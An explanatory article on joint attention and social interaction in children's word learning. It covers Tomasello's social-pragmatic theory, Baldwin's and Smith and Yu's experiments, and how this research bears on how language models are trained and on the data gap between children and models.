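# Joint attention and social interaction in children's language learning, and what they imply for language models

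## What a child and a language model each learn from

Joint attention occurs when two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. For example, a parent and a one-year-old are in joint attention when they look from a toy to each other and back. Developmental psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, partly because it offers an explanation of how children learn what words mean. The American psychologist Michael Tomasello built the best-known social account of word learning on it. More recently, this research has entered a debate about language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products. These models acquire fluent language mostly by predicting text, without joint attention. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether models therefore learn language differently from people and whether they end up knowing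 something different.

### The problem of reference

People use words to pick out objects, events and other people, which philosophers call reference. The thing a word picks out on a given occasion is its referent. Kennington (2026) points out in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that reference to physical objects makes up a high proportion of what children say while learning their first language. A child therefore has to work out early what words refer to.

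Working out what a word means is harder than it looks. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "gavagai". The linguist will write down "rabbit", but the word might also mean "animal", "white", "it's running" or "dinner", or, more strangely, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Seeing more rabbits will rule out some of these meanings, but not the attached part, which is there whenever the rabbit is. Quine was arguing about translation, and drew a radical conclusion about meaning in general. Psychologists use the example more modestly, to illustrate the problem a child faces in learning a word. When an adult in a kitchen says "whisk", the child may see a bowl, an egg, a metal thing with a handle, a stirring motion and the color yellow, and has to work out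 which of them the adult meant.

Some scenes make it much easier for a child to work out what a word means. In Stanford Engineering's interview *The future of language learning*, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank compares two. In one, parents talk fast over a baby's head about a credit card bill, something the baby has never seen and cannot see now. In the other, an adult uses short, repetitive phrases to talk about the toy the child is already playing with, while they both look at it and the adult points. The child can work out what "ball" means, then use it to work out "kick" when the adult says "kick the ball". Children can also help by showing or saying that they don't know a word. Frank describes an experiment in which researchers put out a ball and another toy, asked for the ball, and then asked for "the blicket", a made-up word. His impression is that younger children may just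 look puzzled, while older ones may ask, or guess and wait for the adult to confirm it.

### Joint attention and when it appears

Two strangers at a bus stop can watch the same dog without joint attention, even if one notices that the other is watching it. Joint attention requires each to be aware that the other is watching. This matters in the theory of word learning because a child who knows that the adult is attending to the dog, and that the adult knows the child is too, has a reason to think the adult's next word is about the dog and meant for the child.

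There is some evidence that children care about this difference. According to Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines*, a child who is looking at an object when a loudspeaker plays a word tends not to attach the word to the object. In another study, children followed a robot's gaze to an object but did not learn the name the robot gave for it. That is a single study, and a robot is an odd teacher in other ways too, but it does show that children can follow a speaker's gaze without learning what the speaker's word means.

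Awareness is hard to observe in an infant who cannot yet talk, so researchers record whether the infant looks back and forth between an object and someone's face, follows a pointing finger, or holds something up to show it. Much of the later disagreement is about how much understanding this behaviour implies.

The behaviours usually appear between about 9 and 15 months. Before that, infants turn roughly where an adult turns, but from around nine months they begin to follow gaze to a particular object more dependably and to check the adult's face. They start pointing around their first birthday, and psychologists distinguish two uses. Infants point to request, as when one points at a biscuit and fusses until it arrives, and they point to share, as when one points at an aeroplane, looks round at the adult, and is content once the adult has looked and said something. Theorists give pointing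 to share so much weight because it is the only one of the two whose whole aim is joint attention. By 15 months, most typically developing children in these studies do all of this. The ages are averages, and the order in which the two kinds of pointing appear varies between children.

### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. The largest version of Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 4 has about 31 billion parameters. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Gemma 4's list has 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

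The network then does one thing over and over. It takes in a stretch of tokens and gives every entry on the list a probability of coming next. The training program compares this with the token that does come next in the text. The usual measure of error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token. In base 2 the unit is the bit: a token given a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one quarter costs 2 bits, and so on. Take the sentence "The baby kicked the ball." With invented but plausible probabilities, the network's errors would be these:

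| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | baby | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| The baby | kicked | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| The baby kicked | the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| The baby kicked the | ball | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| The baby kicked the ball | . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The program works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the error, and moves all of them a small step in the better direction. Next time, "ball" might get a probability of 0.26 in that position, for an error of 1.94 bits. In practice, each step averages over a large batch of texts, and training takes many steps. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. A network that keeps lowering its error on varied text has to learn that "the" comes before nouns, and that babies kick balls more often than they kick ceilings.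 It learns this from which words occur together, without ever encountering a ball. This is called distributional learning.

Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training. GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, was pre-trained only on text, as are many of the small models that researchers build to compare with children. Current products are pre-trained on more than text. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists web documents, code, images, speech and other audio, and video in the pre-training data. The models then went through post-training, which used three kinds of material. Instruction-tuning data are typically requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.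 Human-preference data record which of several answers people liked better, and one can ask whether such feedback is a kind of interaction. Google also trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps.

So "trained only on text" is true of GPT-3's pre-training and of many research models, but false of Gemini 3 Pro from the first stage of training. Anyone who bases an argument about language models on that phrase needs to specify which models they mean. Training on images and video still doesn't put a model in a child's position, though. A captioned photograph gives the words something to refer to, but it doesn't provide a partner who is looking at it too.

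### How much language each receives

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so researchers estimate the total by sampling some hours and extrapolating. Their estimates span a factor of ten. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the soft upper limit at about a million words a month and the lower figure, for children in homes with little talk, at about 100,000. At those rates, a child hears 6 to 60 million words by age five. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses the same monthly range and gives an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three. Frank gives no figure for age ten, but the monthly rates imply 12 to 120 million words, not counting anything the child has read.

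These totals include repetitions and all the talk around the child, even talk about credit card bills, so the amount a baby could learn from is smaller.

*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of the same name, says the model was pre-trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Tokens are not words, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several common words into one token. With any of the other tokenizers its developers compared, the same text comes to more than 15 trillion tokens. The text also includes a good deal of code and mathematics, and several languages.

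| Learner | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age three | 3.6 to 40 million words | Monthly minimum times 36; upper bound from Frank's 2026 paper |
| Child by age ten | 12 to 120 million words | Monthly rates in Frank's 2023 paper times 120; no reading |
| Literate adult of 20 | up to about 400 million words | Frank's 2023 paper; speech plus two or three books a week |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens | Frank's 2023 paper |
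| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion tokens | *Motif 3*, by its own tokenizer |

If a token is roughly a word, Motif 3 was trained on at least 300,000 times as much language as a three-year-old has experienced, and between 100,000 and a million times as much as a ten-year-old has. Researchers call this difference the data gap. Popular estimates of it vary. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* puts a typical training set at more than a trillion words, 1,000 times what an average 13-year-old has experienced. That would mean a billion words by age 13, about six times the total at Frank's upper rate. By Frank's figures, even a one-trillion-word training set is more than 6,000 times the child's total.

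The gap matters more because children make progress with language early in childhood. In August 2026, Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers produce sentences after some 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2, a small model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). Proposed explanations for the difference range from inborn knowledge to the sights and conversation partners that accompany a child's words.

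### Input, process and competence

People who compare children with language models often make several claims at once. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Gert Westermann attributes the apparent ease with which children learn to the active role they take "within a rich social and physical world". This combines a claim about what children receive with a claim about what they do with it, and neither is about what they know at the end.

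No one seriously disputes that children and language models receive different input, both in the number of words and in whether sights, sounds and a responsive partner accompany them. But different input need not lead to different knowledge. Children at the bottom of Frank's range hear a tenth as much language as children at the top, and Frank notes that they too can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

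A claim about process concerns how the learner changes in response to what it receives. Frank's 2026 paper makes one. Its data are checklists on which parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months and learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, had marked the words their child said, on at least three occasions. Frank treats each word as a bucket and each hearing of it as a drop; when the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. In the fitted model, the log-odds that a child of age *t* says a given word are

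ξ + κ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H* − δ

where δ is the difficulty of the word, ξ the child's basic efficiency, *a*₀ a reference age and *H* a constant for waking hours. The interesting term is κ. If κ is 1, all the drops are the same size, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, at which doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,000. Later drops are much bigger: a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo, having heard it a handful of times.

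Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and tracked how the surprisal of each word fell. The corresponding values clustered around 1. Each time the data doubled, the error that more data could still remove shrank by about the same proportion.

This difference is striking, but its source is less clear. The paper compares parents' reports of the words their children say with a network's probabilities, and Frank acknowledges that the evidence is statistical fit, not experiments on causes. Children's memory and processing speed also improve over these years, which could enlarge the drops without any special way of learning words. The models received only transcripts, while the children also had the room, faces and toys around them. Frank leaves open the possibility that richer interaction with caregivers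 contributes to the acceleration, in which case part of the apparent difference in process is a response to different input.

A claim about competence is about what a learner can do after learning, such as apply words to the right things, understand sentences, and tell what a speaker means. Kennington warns that we cannot assume models capture meaning as people do, but a difference in input or process does not show that they fail to. Showing that takes tests, and Frank (2023) explains why good ones are scarce. Researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with a lot of built-in help, so some of the apparent gap may come from the testing. Most experiments with children also use more than language, which makes it hard to give the same test to a model that takes only text.

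## Tomasello's view that children learn words by working out what speakers mean

Tomasello thinks children learn words in the process of trying to work out what speakers want, rather than by matching sounds with things. Psychologists call this the social-pragmatic theory of word learning; pragmatics is the study of what people do with language in particular situations. The theory draws heavily on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tied the meaning of words to their use, and the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who studied the routines in which infants first communicate. In his handbook chapter *The usage-based theory of language acquisition*, Tomasello describes the theory as a minority position in the field.

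### From a shared activity to a word

Tomasello begins with pointing, because infants point before they talk and a pointing finger carries little information. Someone who points at a clock might mean that the clock is beautiful or that a friend is late. The other person can tell which only from what the two have been doing and noticing together. Tomasello calls this background a joint attentional frame. It consists of the shared activity and the things that matter to it, so it leaves out most of what the child can see. When a father and daughter are washing a doll, the frame includes the doll and the water but not the light switch. It can also include things that neither can see, such as the towel in the next room.

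Infants seem to rely on such frames before they have many words. Tomasello describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds tidied up toys with an adult. When that adult pointed to a toy across the room, the children fetched it and tidied it away. When someone who had just come in pointed to the same toy in the same way, the children looked at it with the newcomer or handed it over. The children were tidying in both cases, so their own activity can't explain the difference. They interpreted the gesture based on what they had been doing with the person pointing.

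Suppose the father washing the doll now looks around and says "Where's the sponge?", and his daughter doesn't know the word "sponge". They have washed the doll often enough for both to know what comes next, which gives them a frame. She also has to understand that he wants her to attend to something and perhaps do something about it, which is his communicative intention. Tomasello (1998), in *Reference*, explains referring in these terms, as intending other people to attend jointly to something.

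The daughter can then narrow down what her father means. The doll is wet, he is looking for something, and the soft yellow thing they usually rub the doll with next is missing. Quine's linguist shared no routine with the speaker, and so had far more meanings to choose from.

The next day she wants the sponge and says "sponge" to her father. This is harder than ordinary copying. A child who copies an adult hammering takes the adult's place and hits the same peg. But the father used the word to direct his daughter's attention, so if she copied him that way, she would be directing her own. She has to swap roles with him and direct his attention. Tomasello calls this role-reversal imitation. He thinks it turns a sound into a symbol that both people understand in the same way, because the child knows the word as both listener and speaker, and knows that her father does too.

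Some infants appear to keep track of both roles before they talk. Tomasello reports diary notes on a 14-month-old boy who wanted his chair pushed up to the table before a meal. When he and his mother stood by the table, he pointed to the chair. On another occasion, when they stood by the chair, he pointed to the table. He seems to have relied on her knowing the routine and pointed only to the part she still needed. Because the notes describe only one child, they illustrate the idea but are not a strong test of it.

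Children usually hear a new word inside a sentence. Tomasello thinks the child first forms an idea of what the whole utterance is for, then works out what each part contributes, a procedure he calls blame assignment. A child who hears "There's the ball", "Gimme my ball" and "Where's your ball?" can work out what "ball" contributes to each of these comments and requests, and can then use it in her own utterances. The argument is most persuasive for words that don't name anything visible, such as "of", which Tomasello's daughter learned from phrases like "piece of ice" and "scared of monsters".

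### Word learning as cultural learning

Children can use these same abilities to learn many things besides words. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993) argue in *Cultural learning* that how children acquire the skills and conventions of the people around them depends on how well they understand other people's intentions and beliefs. Tomasello's chapter gives the example of a girl who watches her father staple two sheets of paper together. If she understands that he wants to join them, and that pressing down drives the staple through, she can use a new stapler that works by squeezing, but if she has only copied his movements, she won't know what to do. In the same way, a child who understands what a word contributed to someone's utterance can use the word in a new one.

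Other psychologists thought that children needed more help than this. They proposed that children bring assumptions to word learning, usually called constraints. The best known is Ellen Markman's whole-object assumption, that a new word names a whole object unless something suggests otherwise. This would rule out Quine's suggestion that the word might name an attached part of the rabbit. *Names for Things… and Actions and Events* (Levine, Strother-Garcia and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, lists such constraints alongside social cues and statistical learning as possible solutions to the problem. Tomasello objects that young children also have to learn words like "give" and "gone", and that a strong preference for objects would make such words harder to learn.

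Tomasello and Akhtar (1995), in *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions*, tested how children decide what a new word refers to. An adult used a curved plastic chute to drop a toy or catapult it into the air. Just as an unfamiliar toy went down or flew up, the adult exclaimed "Modi!" The children, who were 27 months old on average, could have taken the word as a name for the toy or for the action.

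The groups differed in what the adult did during the two minutes beforehand. With 12 of the children, she had already played with the toy in several other ways, so only the action was new. With another 12, she had already performed the action with a ball, a cup and a spoon, so only the toy was new. Later she said "Show me modi", leaving out the little words that would have marked "modi" as a noun or a verb. The children had learned it as a word for whichever element was new. Twelve more children went through the same play without hearing the word, so Tomasello and Akhtar could check what children would do with the toys anyway. In a second experiment, children took the word to name the action if the adult had first prepared for them to perform it, and otherwise took it to name the object.

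Tomasello and Akhtar conclude that if children do have a whole-object assumption, other evidence overrides it very easily. But Markman's assumption allows for exceptions, so children could still have a preference that is easily overridden. In *The Pragmatics of Word Learning*, Tomasello (1997) says his experiments show that constraints are insufficient for word learning, but not that they are unnecessary. The stronger claim, that children need no constraints at all, rests on the argument that social understanding already does what constraints are supposed to do.

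### Whose attention the child follows

If joint attention helps children learn words, speech during it should help them more than other speech. Tomasello and Farrar filmed 24 children with their mothers at 15 and 21 months for *Joint attention and early language* (1986), and picked out the episodes of joint attention, such as play with a toy. During these episodes, mothers and children talked more, the mothers used shorter sentences, and conversations lasted longer. Children had larger vocabularies at 21 months if their mothers referred more often to objects that already had the child's attention, and smaller vocabularies if their mothers referred more often to objects in order to redirect the child's attention. Nothing the researchers measured outside the episodes was related to the children's language.

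These correlations could arise because mothers more often redirect children who are hard to engage or slow to talk. Tomasello and Farrar therefore also taught new words to ten 17-month-olds. The children learned a word better when the adult named an object they were already attending to than when the adult used the word to draw their attention to another object. Ten children is a small sample, but the adult decided what to name and when, so the children's talkativeness can't explain the result.

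Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello (1998), in *Social cognition, joint attention, and communicative competence from 9 to 15 months of age*, saw 24 infants once a month for seven months and tested joint engagement, gaze and point following, imitation, gestures, language and some nonsocial skills. The social skills appeared in a regular order. Infants first shared attention with an adult, then followed the adult's attention to something else, then directed the adult's attention themselves. Infants who were early with one of these skills tended to be early with the others, as one would expect if the skills all depend on a new understanding of other people. The nonsocial skills had no predictable place in the sequence. The infants' earliest gestures and words were also related to how much time they spent in joint engagement with their mothers and how much their mothers' talk followed their focus.

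Later research is less clear about who should follow whose attention. Lee and Lew-Williams (2022), in *The dynamic functions of social cues during children's word learning*, cite a 2013 study in which vocabulary growth was related to how often infants followed their mothers' attention, rather than how often mothers followed theirs. This poses little difficulty for Tomasello's view, since following someone else's attention is the skill he thinks matters. But it suggests that children benefit from more than hearing adults name what the children are already looking at.

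The benefit of following a child's focus has a simpler explanation. A child who is already looking at a ball when she hears "ball" can learn the word by connecting what she sees with what she hears, without thinking about the speaker. To test this explanation against Tomasello's, an experimenter has to name something the child is not looking at.

Dare Baldwin did so in two experiments. Baldwin (1991), in *Infants' contribution to the achievement of joint reference*, taught 64 infants, aged 16 to 19 months, new names for new toys. Sometimes the adult looked at and named the toy that the infant was looking at, and sometimes a different one. An infant who simply paired each name with the toy in their own view would attach it to the wrong toy when the adult was naming a different one. The infants showed no tendency to make this mistake.

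Avoiding a wrong link between a word and a toy is easier than learning the right one, though. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, tested 48 infants in three age groups. At 14 and 15 months, they failed to form stable links between names and toys even when they had been looking at the right toy. Only the 18- and 19-month-olds could learn the name of a toy that the adult was looking at when they were not. Baldwin asked half of the infants a question such as "Where's the peri?" and the other half "Where's the one you like?", to check that correct answers didn't just reflect a liking for one toy. This left only 24 infants to answer the question about the word. Baldwin also had the adult name a toy while looking at it in a bucket, where the infant couldn't see it. The infant then saw a different toy before seeing the one in the bucket. Tomasello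 and Akhtar report that 19-month-olds still connected the word with the toy in the bucket.

### Words for things that are not in view

Baldwin's infants could use the speaker's gaze to work out which object a word named. Tomasello and his colleagues then asked what children do when gaze isn't enough. *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts* (Tomasello and Barton, 1994) reports four studies with two-year-olds; "nonostensive" means that nobody shows the child the thing while naming it. In one task the adult said "Let's find the gazzer" and searched among five objects that had no familiar name. With some children she found the gazzer immediately, while with others she first picked up two objects and rejected them with obvious disappointment, then found a third and was delighted. She said nothing while searching.

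The children learned the word equally well in both conditions. They did not attach it to the first object the adult picked up after saying it, which a learner who relied on closeness in time would have done. Tomasello and Barton found the same with verbs. The adult said "Let's go twang it" and then performed one action on purpose and another clumsily, as if by accident. Even when the accident came first, the children took "twang" to mean the deliberate action.

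Tomasello, Strosberg and Akhtar (1996), in *Eighteen-month-old children learn words in non-ostensive contexts*, repeated the search with 48 children who were only 18 months old, and these children also learned the word. The researchers then gave another 60 children a harder task, which began with several rounds of a game in which a particular object was always in a toy barn. The adult then said "Let's find the toma" and went to the barn, but for some of the children it wouldn't open. Those children had seen the toma in earlier rounds, when nobody had named it, and did not see it again until the test. They learned the word as well as the children for whom the barn had opened.

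These experiments are important to Tomasello because the toma was hidden when the adult named it and stayed hidden afterwards. A child who attached words to what was in front of her might have taken "toma" to mean the barn. To choose the right object later, she had to remember what was usually in the barn and, on Tomasello's interpretation, understand that the adult was trying to get it.

Akhtar and Tomasello found that two-year-olds could similarly learn a word for an action. In the example in Tomasello's chapter, an adult and a child played a game in which only Big Bird went on a swing. The adult later picked up Big Bird and said "Let's meek Big Bird", but the swing was missing, so the child never saw the action after hearing the word. When the adult handed over a new toy and said "Meek it", the children searched for the swing and used it.

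Even younger infants have some of the memory this requires. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) describe studies in which 12-month-olds who hear about a hidden object look at something connected with it, such as a cover of the same color. Over the next few months, infants get better at recalling absent objects without such reminders.

The search studies are strong evidence against the simplest kind of association, in which children link a word to whatever they see when they hear it, but weaker evidence against other kinds. The adult's delight might make one object easier to remember, and her walk to the barn might remind the child of the missing toy. The child could then link the word to the remembered object without thinking about what the adult wanted. Critics have offered a similar explanation for a related 1996 experiment, in which two-year-olds took a new word to name the toy that was new to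 the adult.

The children's ages also limit the conclusion. Many children say their first words at around 12 months, but the youngest children in the search studies were 18 months old. Pomiechowska and Csibra write in *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* that researchers still disagree about whether young infants can use such social information to interpret new words. Children might therefore learn their very first words differently from those they learn at two.

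### From single verbs to grammar

To explain grammar, Tomasello adds a second ability, pattern-finding, which includes sorting things into categories, noticing analogies, and keeping track of which words occur where. Distributional learning, which language models rely on, is therefore one part of his theory. But he thinks children look for patterns in what people use utterances to do as well as in the words. From "More milk" and "More grapes" a child can form the construction "More \_\_", which serves to ask for more of something. Adults also have much more abstract constructions. Anyone who knows English can tell roughly what happened in "The dax got mibbed by the gazzer", and who did it to whom, without knowing any of its content words.

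The early steps are easiest to see with one verb. Naigles, Hoff and Vear asked parents to write down the first ten times that their child used each of 34 common verbs. A sample page from *Presenting the Diary Method* shows what a girl called Heather did with "pull":

| Date | What Heather said |
|---|---|
| 2 October | Pull |
| 3 October | Pull |
| 5 December | I pulling |
| 8 December | Uncle, pull; Pulling; Auntie, pull (twice) |
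| 3 January | Mommy, pull me |
| 13 January | I pull that; I pull this |

Tomasello would count even the first "Pull" as a whole utterance, because a child can use a single word with the right tone of voice to make a complete request or comment. Two months later Heather also mentions who is pulling, and a month after that, who or what is to be pulled. By mid-January she may have a pattern like "I pull \_\_", with a slot for the object. Tomasello hypothesizes that a child at this stage has a pattern for "pull" only, rather than the general English pattern of subject, verb and object, so the pattern doesn't yet help her use "push". He calls such a pattern a verb island.

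Testing whether he is right requires records of several verbs, because the question is whether children apply what they learn about one verb to others. Tomasello (1992) kept a detailed diary of his daughter's speech during her second year of life and found little sign that she did this. She used "cut" only in the pattern "Cut \_\_", while in the same period she used "draw" in several, including "Draw \_\_ on \_\_" and "Draw \_\_ for \_\_". The best guide to how she would use a verb on a given day was how she had used it in the preceding days, and her use of other verbs that day was a much poorer guide.

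Experiments with invented verbs give better evidence, because the experimenter knows exactly how the child has heard the verb used. Tomasello and Patricia Brooks showed children one character doing something to another, and described it only with sentences like "The sock is tamming". They then asked "What is the doggie doing?", which invites an answer like "He's tamming the car". Only 6 percent of two-year-olds and 19 percent of children aged two and a half gave such an answer. Nearly all of them could use an invented verb with an object after hearing it used that way, so the difficulty was not sentence length. Abbot-Smith, Lieven and Tomasello (2001) describe the ability to use a verb in a new sentence pattern as growing gradually between the ages of two and three.

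Tomasello thinks that children reach the general pattern by comparing their verb islands. A child who can say who hits whom, who chases whom and who kisses whom may notice that the one who acts comes first each time. Childers and Tomasello (2001) suggest that she needs a "critical mass" of such verbs, but say that nobody knows exactly how many or which kinds, which leaves an important part of the theory rather vague.

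Detailed recordings of other children partly support him. Pine, Lieven and Rowland (1998), in *Comparing different models of the development of the English verb category*, studied 12 children during their first six months of combining words. The children used correct word order and verb endings from quite early on, but they also relied heavily on particular words. Theakston, Maslen and colleagues (2012), in *The acquisition of the active transitive construction in English*, followed a boy called Thomas between the ages of two and three. His earliest subject-verb-object sentences reflected how he had already been using the same verbs, and he moved towards adult use sooner with the verbs he had learned first.

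Other researchers think that children's knowledge of grammar is more general than their speech reveals. Naigles reported in 1990 that two-year-olds who heard "The duck is glorping the bunny" looked longer at a scene in which the duck acted on the bunny than at one in which both did the same thing side by side. Tomasello replied that the comparison sentence was "The bunny and the duck are glorping", so the children might have relied on the word "and". In a reply to Tomasello, *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition* (2002), Cynthia Fisher argued that researchers need to study how abstract knowledge and knowledge of particular words work together. The dispute is partly about how to weigh what children say against where they look. Tomasello's account of word learning could be correct even if children had abstract grammar at two.

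Once children generalize, they sometimes go too far. Around age three they say things like "Don't giggle me". Parents seldom correct such grammar explicitly, so Tomasello has to explain how children stop. Part of his answer is that the more often a child has heard a verb in one construction, the less likely she is to use it in another. In one experiment, children between three and eight were more willing to say "I arrived it" than "I comed it". He also thinks children notice what speakers avoid saying. If an adult says "He made the rabbit disappear" when a child would have expected "He disappeared the rabbit", the child may conclude that people don't use the shorter version. In another experiment, children learned from alternatives like this at four and a half, but not at two and a half.

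Tomasello argues that understanding what speakers mean also helps children learn sentence structure, and he uses this to answer the best-known argument for inborn grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that English speakers turn "The man who is smoking is tall" into "Is the man who is smoking tall?" A child who had learned only to move the first "is" to the front would say "Is the man who smoking is tall?" Chomsky claimed that children almost never hear the sentences that would teach them the right rule. Tomasello cites a search of texts and speech to children that found such sentences, but he doubts that children need them. If a child understands that a speaker uses "the man who is smoking" to pick out one man, she has no reason to take a word out of the middle of it.

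For the same reason, Tomasello argued in 2003 that the neural-network models of the time could not explain language acquisition. They relied almost entirely on distributional learning and included no account of what utterances are for. He extended his argument to artificial agents in 2025. Today's language models produce fluent, grammatical text, which shows that distributional learning can achieve far more than those early networks did. But his claim was about how children learn, so a machine that achieves a similar result in a different way does not refute it.

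### What apes lack

Tomasello thinks that other primates share our ability to find patterns but not the social skills needed to acquire symbols. If apes can find patterns and still don't develop anything like human language, language must require more than pattern-finding.

*Why don't apes point?* (Tomasello, 2006) describes an experiment in which one person hid food or a toy in one of three containers. A second person, the helper, at first tilted the container that held it so that the ape or child could see inside. The helper then switched to signs, such as pointing at the container while looking back and forth between it and the subject. As a group, the apes chose at chance. Tomasello thinks this was because they didn't understand the pointing as an attempt to tell them something useful.

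People start to give such help very early. In a study that Tomasello describes in his chapter, 12-month-olds pointed to show an adult where to find something she was looking for, even though they didn't want it themselves. Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) discuss an earlier theory that treated infant pointing as a kind of tool use, in which the infant uses an adult to get an object or an object to get an adult's attention. Pointing to help someone else fits neither description well. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) report that apes, by contrast, didn't try to start joint attention by gesturing. Unlike one-year-old children, the apes also didn't use what they had shared with a person to work out exactly what that person was looking at.

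Tomasello changed his mind about what this difference is. In the 1990s he thought that apes did not understand that others have intentions. Later experiments persuaded him that they do understand what others are trying to do, at least in simple cases, so this understanding could no longer be what sets people apart. Tomasello, Carpenter, Call and colleagues (2005) proposed that the difference is shared intentionality, the ability and the wish to form goals and attend to things together with someone else. Two people carrying a table share a goal in this sense, unlike two people who happen to be walking the same way. Each carrier adjusts to the other because both know that they are carrying it together.

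This changes the claim about language. In the earlier version, a child needed to read the speaker's intentions. In the later one, she must also want to share attention and experience, and be able to think of an activity as something she and her partner are doing together. Tomasello and his colleagues argue that linguistic symbols, social norms and institutions all come out of such activities. They also say some children with autism understand intentional action but do not take part in shared intentionality, which makes children who have little joint attention an important test of the theory.

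In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello (2024) describes when these abilities develop. At 9 to 12 months, infants become able to act jointly with a partner and to take account of different perspectives. At three or four years, they begin to think as members of a group, with shared standards of right and wrong. Applied to language, the first change would explain why words begin to appear around the first birthday, although infants have been hearing speech since birth. The second could explain why an older child may object to the wrong word. By then she understands that "sponge" is what people in general call the object, beyond just her and her father.

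The ape comparison can't establish all of this by itself. Apes differ from people in memory, vocal control and upbringing, as well as in their interest in sharing attention, and any of these differences might help explain why they don't talk. The comparison is also weak evidence about machines, because pattern-finding may be enough for a network trained on trillions of words even if it isn't enough for an ape.

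## The rival view that attention and repeated pairing are enough

Tomasello thinks that a child who learns the word "toma" from an adult trying to open a toy barn has worked out what the adult wants. The psychologists Linda Smith and Chen Yu think infants can start learning words without working this out. A parent who holds up a toy, or waits until the child is looking at it before naming it, makes sure that the child sees the toy while hearing the word. The child then only has to look, listen and remember, while the parent has to work out what interests the child and say the word at the right moment.

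Parents don't always manage this, so Smith and Yu also need to explain how children learn from less helpful moments. They think a child can put off deciding what a word means until she has heard it several times.

### Learning from several unclear scenes

Suppose a child hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball. She can't tell which word goes with which object. Later she hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog. If she remembers both occasions, she can match "ball" to the ball, the only object that was there both times. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. It makes Quine's problem less daunting because children don't have to solve it from a single hearing, as *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* points out.

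Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested 28 infants aged about 12 months and 27 aged about 14 months. They used six invented words, such as "bosa" and "gasser", and six brightly colored shapes. Each infant watched 30 slides while sitting on their mother's lap, and the mother kept her eyes shut so she couldn't influence where the infant looked. Each slide showed two shapes for four seconds while a loudspeaker played two words, with no clue to which word went with which shape. Every word came up ten times, always with its own shape. The other shape varied, so any one wrong shape appeared with the word only twice on average. The training took less than four minutes, including slides of Sesame Street characters that kept the infants watching.

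Smith and Yu then played one word at a time and showed its shape next to one of the other shapes. Infants usually look longer at an object when they hear its name, and 46 of the 55 infants looked longer on average at the right shape. In each age group, the preference was reliable for four of the six words.

Nobody in this experiment pointed at anything or wanted anything, so the infants could not have relied on reading someone's intentions. This is good evidence that they can learn pairings without social help. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that children who hear a word from a loudspeaker tend not to attach it to the object they are looking at. Perhaps the studies measured different things. An infant needs only an association between a sound and a sight to look longer at a shape, while a child who knows a word also expects other people to use it for the same thing. Smith and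 Yu leave open whether the infants had formed definite guesses or only stronger and weaker associations.

The slides were also much simpler than a kitchen. Smith and Yu argue that a richer environment could sometimes make learning easier. In their experiments with adults, people learned more pairs from a set of 18 words and objects than from a set of 9, because in the larger set a wrong object is less likely to appear repeatedly with the same word. But those adults saw only a few objects at a time. In *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, Smith, Suanda and Yu acknowledge that gaps in the evidence prevent a confident conclusion about whether infants begin learning language this way.

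### How infants simplify what they see

A room may look less cluttered to an infant than to an adult. Oppenheimer (2026) reports in *Baby Geniuses* that Yu put eye trackers on his own children early in his career and discovered that they often couldn't see what he was pointing at. Infants have short arms, so whatever they hold is close to their eyes. A toy 20 centimeters away looks three times as wide as it would at 60 centimeters and covers about nine times as much of the view. It may also hide the things behind it. When an infant picks up a cup and looks at it, the cup therefore becomes the obvious candidate for the meaning of the next word she hears, even if she knows nothing about the speaker.

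This works only if the parent then names the cup. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, an eye-tracking study of scenes from the infant's point of view, describes infants' attention as selective in this way. When the named object is big and central, infants are likely to look at it and can learn the word immediately. When something else stands out more, they may link the word to the wrong object, and will need to hear it in other situations to correct the mistake. Attention and cross-situational learning therefore complement each other.

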